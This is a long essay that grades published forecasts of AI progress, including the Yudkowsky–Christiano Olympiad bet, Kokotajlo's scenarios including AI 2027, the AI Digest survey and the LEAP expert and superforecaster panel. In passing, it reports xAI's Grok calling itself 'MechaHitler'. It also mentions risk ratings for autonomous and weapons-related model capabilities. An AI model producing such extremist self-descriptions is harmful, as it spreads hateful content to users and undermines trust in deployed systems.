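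Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly. They asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey also gave the most direct explanation for the superforecasters' low AI forecasts, which was that many of them suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. Anyone who followed AI through headlines, McCluskey wrote, would see 75 years of overstatement and have little reason to expect the pattern to change. McCluskey found it hard to get them to look closely enough at the recent work to see why this time might be different. The main exception was a participant who thought nobody knew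 how a machine could understand causality. After McCluskey recommended the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, that participant came to think the problem might be solvable.

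## How did published arguments for fast or slow AI progress fare?

A group's median combines forecasts that people made for different reasons, so it is hard to tell from the result which arguments were good. Some forecasters have published their predictions and reasoning under their own names, so readers can check both, as Steinhardt did with his own forecasts for MATH. But these forecasters chose their own questions, and other people have chosen which of their predictions to remember.

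### The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet

The bet on Olympiad gold grew out of a long argument in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Christiano, recorded in chat logs and comments, about how AI would transform the world. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries, with investment growing to match, so that any world-changing system would have slightly weaker predecessors. Yudkowsky thought important technologies, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, often began as odd prototypes in areas where few people were investing.

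Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on. Both were willing to extend current trends for a few years, and their sharpest disagreements were about events shortly before the end of the world, too late for the winner of a bet to collect. Theorem proving was an exception. Christiano planned to forecast it by "drawing straight-ish lines through metrics" from existing research. Yudkowsky saw "a lot of latent potential" in the field and suspected that one missing trick was holding it back. He said he would not be surprised at all if AI succeeded at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance.

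A commenter then mentioned that Metaculus gave the Olympiad challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled this to "at least 16%". Christiano first said less than 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten years of problems and medal thresholds. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. No AI news had come out in the meantime, so he later said the change corrected his views about the Olympiad and had little bearing on his skill at forecasting AI.

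*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* covered the contests from 2022 to 2025 and required an AI built before the contest. Christiano gave more detail before the 2025 contest in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs formally or in ordinary language, but only complete solutions would count. It had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

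In July 2025 Google DeepMind met these terms, and Christiano conceded. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Olympiad coordinators marked its answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI announced that its own model had solved the same five problems.

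Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal probably wouldn't happen, but he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained one bit. Christiano pointed out that even this may be too generous, because each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most. The bet therefore tested their quick estimates more than their overall views of AI.

Christiano was partly right about what machines would find difficult. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, and the one problem that neither system solved in 2025 was a hard combinatorics problem. He had separately put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, but Yudkowsky never gave a figure of his own, so Christiano earned no credit for that forecast. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in an easy year,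 but the winners were language models writing in prose. Yudkowsky's "latent potential" is consistent with this, but it would have been consistent with almost any other route to a gold medal.

Both men in the bet argued from models of how AI develops, so it does not compare an argument-driven forecaster with a base-rate one. Christiano tended to rely on trends but had almost none to extend, and he reached 8% by asking how a machine would handle particular problems. Yudkowsky's figure was double a crowd's forecast, and nobody recorded the crowd's methods.

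### What the gold medals showed

Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, called medals "a fickle metric" in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* The threshold for gold depends on how the students do, and the problems that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for students.

The results strengthened this objection. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five problems that AI solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. AI had already solved harder problems than these five. In May 2025 a version of Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and in 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved one rated 40. The 2025 IMO therefore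 had no problems between the difficulty AI could already handle and one that was far too hard for it.

Epoch AI did find progress in reliability. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

A lucky set of problems may have decided the bet, though Christiano had allowed for this when he raised his forecast to 8%. That possibility makes the medal weaker evidence about AI's mathematical ability, but it doesn't change who won the bet or by how much.

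The mathematician Daniel Litt urged similar caution that month. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon", and answered "Obviously not". He didn't predict a long wait, since he added that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, proved the hypothesis 16 months later, in November 2026. Even careful readers of the Olympiad results had very little warning of what AI would do in mathematics in 2026.

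### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, the month Steinhardt's contest began, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an account of how AI would develop over the next five years. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) notes that this was more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

The most quoted verdict is the one on Kokotajlo's earlier scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: "He got it all right." The post then lists some exceptions. Although Kokotajlo is known for expecting fast progress, he predicted two events too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not happen. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, was not a neutral judge, because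 he had just written another scenario with Kokotajlo, which the post introduced.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* scored individual predictions for correctness. Its author found them "generally very impressive" and the overall pace accurate, though accuracy fell from one year to the next. One of the best predictions was that by 2023 AI revenue would be enough to recover training costs within a year or so. The evaluator admitted that the scores were subjective, and changed several of them after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, another of Kokotajlo's co-authors on the later scenario.

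Kokotajlo's essay is good evidence that someone reasoning about causes could foresee the general direction of AI several years ahead. It can't show that he would have beaten Hypermind's forecasters, because he answered none of their questions and gave few probabilities that could be scored.

### AI 2027

The later scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates programming and then AI research. The automated researchers speed up further progress, and by the end of 2027 the company has AI far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trend extrapolation, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

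*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median forecasts were later because they also thought AGI might take much longer.

They have graded the scenario by comparing how far each measure has moved with how far they said it would. At 75% of the scenario's pace, events take four months to cover what the story covers in three. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, from Kokotajlo's organisation, put the pace in early 2026 at roughly 65%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated 70–90%. Todd cites that range in calling AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, and he compared its revenue forecast with the actual figure. These are some of the individual results:

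| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading US company's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models' lag behind the US leader, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
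| Annual revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The average pace hides large errors in both directions. The best SWE-bench score, 72% when the authors wrote, rose only about a fifth as much as they predicted. Revenue was about 70% higher than they predicted, even though critics had mostly said the scenario's forecasts were too high.

The two overall grades aren't directly comparable because the authors dropped their mid-2025 benchmark predictions and their late-2025 predictions about computing power from the August estimate. Dropping the SWE-bench miss probably raised the average. Their largest remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it.

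One important measure, how much AI speeds up its developers' own research, can't be observed directly. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors called the estimate "more of an educated guess". The authors had scored very badly on this measure, partly because they had changed their minds about how large the speed-up already was in April 2025.

Outside graders have sometimes been more favorable than the authors. *Checking in on AI-2027* reported in autumn 2025 that events were about a month behind the scenario. A one-month delay after six months is about 83% of the predicted pace, well above the authors' figure of 65%. The figures differ partly because the graders counted different things, and most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule while the numerical ones lagged.

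The authors' expectations have changed more than their grades. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

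In November they revised again. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their mathematical model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by that date below 4%. All the authors now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

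This result is better for the scenario's central argument than for the model its authors built afterwards. But METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, so the five-month lead is very uncertain. The revision is also a new forecast, and the events that made AI 2027 famous are not due until next year.

### Arguments that expected too much

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

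These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad. They are weaker evidence about his technical claim, because a program might read scans better than radiologists do and still leave them plenty of work. Hinton went from a forecast about one task to advice about a whole occupation, and the surveys of AI researchers show that people can forecast tasks and occupations very differently.

Company leaders usually make shorter-term predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected a world "in three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, checked the first claim seven months later. It concluded that the claim was not yet true, even on the charitable reading that Amodei meant only Anthropic's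 own code. Amodei had recently suggested that it was true.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger's follow-up a year after Amodei's prediction, was more forgiving. The blogger had expected to find the prediction laughable but decided that Amodei was wrong mainly because his remarks were "too facile". AI can write close to 90% of the lines of code while people still do much of the design and checking, so whether the prediction was right depends on what "writing the code" includes.

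*2025 in AI predictions* quotes a more extreme claim from Elon Musk, that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive in 2025. He added, "If it doesn’t happen this year, next year for sure." AI Forecast Ledger has already marked a 2025 version of this claim as missed, but the deadline he was sure about is the end of 2026.

Todd found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Events they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. That error is serious for anyone planning the next quarter, but small compared with the AI researchers' 28-year miss on the Millennium problem. Company leaders have a commercial reason to exaggerate, but they also see what their labs are building, so their more accurate forecasts don't necessarily come from better arguments.

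### Arguments that expected too little

The same 2025 collection quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying in July 2025 that people would likely see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". Todd recounts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called this forecast "pure fantasy". AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after Schmidt's forecast, which may have been a few months early but was much closer than Marcus's view. Marcus gave no probability or date, so it isn't possible to calculate how many bits he lost.

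In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan reported on his blog, *Bet On It*, that ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his midterm exams. He then bet that no AI would earn A grades on five out of six such exams before the end of January 2029. GPT-4 got an A within about two months, and Caplan lost. He had a long unbeaten record in public bets, many of them against dramatic change, but AI was an unusually bad subject on which to assume that little would change.

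A single wrong number can also make a detailed argument fail, as happened with Cotra's biological anchors model. The structure of her argument was sound enough, but its conclusion was much too slow. In a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander found that Cotra had been fairly close on how much developers would spend and on the price of computing power. But she had assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task that had become easy, where researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra had said that she was least sure of this part.

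### Which predictions people remember

Public forecasters become known partly because they were right. If 1,000 people each made five independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, about eight or nine people would get at least three right by luck alone, and their old blog posts would be the ones most likely to be shared.

AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias because it records the "loudest" predictions about AI, which tend to be extreme. By September 2026 it had marked one of its five settled entries as a hit, but this 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The one hit is the Olympiad gold medal, credited to Yudkowsky, who had given it a probability of "at least 16%". Because the ledger records only hits and misses, it counts an event he thought unlikely as a successful prediction.

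In a rarely mentioned forecast from the 2021 exchange, Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train AI, would do worse than other companies with a stake in AI because competitors would erode its markup. The same idea had already cost him the previous year, when Nvidia's shares rose 70% and his other chip stocks rose 50%. He said this made him like the bet even more. Nvidia later became the world's most valuable company.

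Christiano also suggested that the value of coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2022 gives $80 million in 2025. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two, so no outcome on this question could count against him. Christiano's record looks worse partly because he was more willing to make predictions that could fail.

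Graders have a lot of freedom even when the prediction is a number. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, when the best figure was $60 billion, *How did Leopold do?* called this his clearest miss. Commenters replied that he was within a factor of two with months still to go. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July, so the forecast was correct if their revenue is added together but not for any single company.

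One remedy is to fix the deadline in advance and stick to it. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions after twelve months, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, although the prediction came true soon afterwards.

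Another approach is to ask many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, did this with readers of his website, who gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of human contestants an AI would beat in a major programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and those who thought it was hype.

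Scenarios are especially hard to score. If a story makes 50 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 200. Some errors are almost certain, so a grader has to decide which ones matter. AI 2027 predicted that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 unless users provoked them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", only partly in response to users, and its authors couldn't decide whether this counted. They also admitted that several passages about how companies train AI were already true when they wrote them.

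AI 2027 is nevertheless a fairer test of Kokotajlo than "What 2026 Looks Like", because it was famous before anyone could know how accurate it would be. Most readers discovered the 2021 essay after it had begun to come true. If that essay had succeeded only by luck, his second scenario would probably have done much worse. By its authors' own grading, events have moved somewhat more slowly than AI 2027 described but in roughly the same order, apart from the section on China.

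## Does the difference persist on questions one or two years ahead?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four of the XPT's AI benchmark questions, but neither group could revise its forecasts after ChatGPT came out. If the superforecasters did worse because they had missed the news about language models, the gap should have closed once chatbots were widely used, whereas a general distrust of forecasts of rapid change should have kept them behind in 2025.

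### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their views were closer to those of the concerned camp in the 2023 adversarial collaboration than to those of a cross-section of AI researchers.

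They forecast the best scores on five benchmarks and two measures of AI's place in the wider world. METR's RE-Bench consists of machine learning problems on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
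| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
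| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was closer than a forecast of no change from the starting values on all five benchmarks and on revenue, and was further off only on public concern. Two of the median benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and one was too high.

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because several errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, whereas Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was about 18.7%. A forecaster who started from 24% and predicted 40% expected a gain of 16 percentage points, but the gain was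 22 points on Epoch AI's measurements. The RE-Bench result is uncertain too, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and other models released late in the year might have done better.

Respondents' written reasons suggest why they missed on Cybench. Some argued from how hard the tasks looked and didn't extend the trend in scores. Others made the causal argument that companies would avoid publishing a high score on a hacking test because it would attract scrutiny, which was plausible but made the forecast worse. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents who overshot argued that laboratories were optimising their models for the test, and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly through the middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and couldn't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%, given that one model or another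 had solved 87% of the problems.

The largest error was on revenue, which many respondents assumed would grow two to three times a year. It grew about 4.8 times. They also started from an outdated figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. The same respondents expected far more public concern about AI than there was, as did AI 2027. People who work on AI may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

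AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the other three questions resolved "yes". On those three, the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on each.

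The weapons forecast failed partly because of the wording. A model could earn a "high" rating either by helping an expert create a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help to create a threat. Many respondents doubted, probably correctly, that models would come up with anything truly new. They gave too little weight to the second criterion, which Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met.

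The last column of the table shows how often respondents' ranges contained the result, among the 111 to 149 people who gave valid ranges on each question. On the five benchmarks the average was 81%, close to the 80% they were aiming for and far better than Carlini's readers did. This average is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because all the ranges on a question are checked against the same result, and there are only seven results. The OSWorld figure was probably calculated before a late correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

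### Why earlier timelines didn't help

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they didn't score any better. Their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher is better, and scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. The median respondent was too high on one benchmark and too low on two, so guessing high on every benchmark did not consistently help.

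People who disagree by decades about when machines will do everything can forecast next year's benchmark scores equally well, because a date for high-level machine intelligence depends both on how fast scores will rise and on how well a high score indicates the ability to do a whole job. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI.

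RE-Bench shows how forecasters can differ on the second judgement. Its problems come one at a time and give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running in parallel. Two forecasters could both expect a system to score 1.1, but one might think that such a system can nearly automate real research, and the other that most of the difficulty lies outside what RE-Bench tests. The 2025 benchmark results would not show which of them is right. The revenue result might, because customers pay for useful work, and revenue was far higher than even this unusually bullish group expected.

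The comparison covers a narrow range of views, though. About 90% of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of the "later" group still expected it much sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had predicted much too slow progress, came third of the 421, which also suggests that a forecaster who was wrong about the long run can still forecast the next twelve months well.

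### How LEAP works

AI Digest surveyed one self-selected crowd, so its results can't show whether superforecasters had caught up with experts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and uses it to ask both groups and the public the same questions. The panel is due to run monthly for at least three years.

Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions with detailed rules for deciding the answer. On numerical questions, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they write down their reasons. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy. In the first three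 surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

LEAP's design addresses a complaint about the XPT, that its experts came disproportionately from effective altruism. People with ties to the movement made up 14% of the experts LEAP first set out to represent but 28% of those who replied. Staff of leading AI laboratories were under-represented, at 8% of respondents instead of 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results hardly changed.

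The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% or so that chance alone would produce. If experts owe their advantage to knowing what laboratories are building, people in the industry should have stood out from the economists. But the groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

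Experts and superforecasters were also closer together than in 2022. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. For example, experts expected driverless taxis to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and superforecasters expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about drugs discovered with AI, which they thought would account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' forecast of 25%.

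Superforecasters also seemed less inclined to expect "rapid progress" by 2030, averaging 14% against 23% for experts and 26% for the public. Panelists were estimating what share of the panel would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, so someone certain that progress would not be rapid could still expect 23% of the panel to say it had been. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that the numbers were easy to misread.

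### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Murphy and colleagues promised to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolved, but the institute doesn't appear to have published that comparison yet. Several forecasts have resolved or become impossible to meet, which allows a rough check.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
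| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The gap seen in the XPT had nearly disappeared on FrontierMath, because both groups' forecasts were too low by about the same amount. The panel made these forecasts in the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%. The end-of-2025 result fell just inside the median expert's middle range of 23% to 41%. Forecasts for later dates were much worse. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years before then. Only 6% of the public had a median forecast of at least 90% for that date, compared with 23% of experts.

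Part of the 2026 jump may come from changes to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems. A correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the highest possible score on the version the panel had in mind may have been well below 100%. That would make the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 somewhat less bad, but it doesn't affect the end-of-2025 result, which came before the revision.

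AI Digest's respondents had come much closer on the end-of-2025 question, with 40% against the LEAP experts' 31%, even though they forecast about six months earlier. OpenAI's inflated figure for o3 helped by raising their forecasts, while LEAP's panelists saw the lower starting score of 19%. Still, the larger difference on this question was between people who followed AI closely enough to subscribe to a newsletter about it and a broad panel of distinguished experts, with superforecasters on the same side as the experts.

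The panelists' reasons show that a base rate alone settles little. Optimists on FrontierMath noted that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and that most benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Pessimists used the same curve to argue that the fastest progress was already over. Both groups used earlier benchmarks as their reference class but disagreed about where on the curve a score of 19% lay.

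Forecasts for coding were also too low. In late 2025, a LEAP survey included a question about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, about five years ahead of the forecast. A commenter pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so comparing only the best single models overstates the change in what AI as a whole could do. The forecast was still too low by either measure.

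The fourth row of the table uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, in this case 80%. Length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the task. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was at least 80% of the rise that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year, and the new figure exceeded the public's forecast.

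A low forecast on these questions can reflect the resolution rules rather than low expectations of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explained his forecasts on whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, and its rules require two years to pass after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, too late for the two years to pass by the end of 2027, so that question should resolve "no". Anyone who gave 2% because they thought AI was hopeless at mathematics will get the same score as Mayland. For 2030, the median forecasts were 20.4% for experts and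 20.5% for superforecasters.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened since early 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In one of his examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

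Todd was also scoring himself. He joined LEAP in August 2025, having argued earlier that year that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that nearly everyone else expected progress to be too slow suits his case. He is fairly hard on his own record, though. Of the five LEAP forecasts he reviewed, three were within his stated ranges or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. He had predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but he puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. That is higher than the institute's 33% and would correspond to eight problems out of 15 instead of five. His forecast of six hours for METR's time horizon by the end of 2026 still looked on track in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

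He blames his early errors mainly on not knowing which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. This compromise resembles what base-rate forecasters are taught to do, and it made his forecasts less accurate on most of these questions.

His comparison is biased towards finding that people expected progress to be too slow, because a benchmark forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low can be proved wrong in July, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. His ranking also isn't based on scores across all of LEAP's questions. It is consistent with the XPT and with the quarter of LEAP forecasts in which superforecasters expected less progress, but the experts had no visible lead on FrontierMath.

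One of the misses he lists may have come from bad data. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown panelists a starting value of 2% from an early draft of an economics paper, which later revised its estimate to about 4.1%. If the 4.1% and 5.7% figures are comparable, the share grew by about 40%. In that case, panelists who expected it to double overestimated its growth, and their forecasts were too low only because they started from 2%.

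### The reversal in spring 2026

By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer reliably the more cautious group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also had a slightly earlier median date for AGI, 2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

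A similar result came in February, when superforecasters were the most bullish group about how soon AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, objected to the word "bullish" and said that the institute's summary left out caveats in the full report. The result is less strange than it sounds, because forecasting is the one subject on which superforecasters are the domain experts.

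Turnover in the panel doesn't explain the change, at least on the one question the institute repeated. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far but still ended up below the experts.

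The superforecasters may have learned from events. They are supposed to revise their forecasts readily, and by April 2026 they had seen AI progress exceed several of them. Panelists can also see each other's predictions, so copying could have brought the superforecasters closer to the experts, but it wouldn't have taken them past the experts on eight-hour tasks.

They may also have changed their reference class. Mayland's interview shows how much can depend on that choice. He started with a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem, and he thought the problems had been around for roughly 100 years on average, which he called "not exactly rapid progress". He still gave a 40% chance of an AI solution by 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because the base rate was outweighed by a claim from the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away.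 But Mayland is one superforecaster describing forecasts from 2025, so his example doesn't show what the group did the following spring.

For driverless taxis, he mostly followed a trend. They provided 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024, and doubling that every year gives his exact forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He considered reasons to depart from the trend, including regulation and the cost of building cars, but kept to it.

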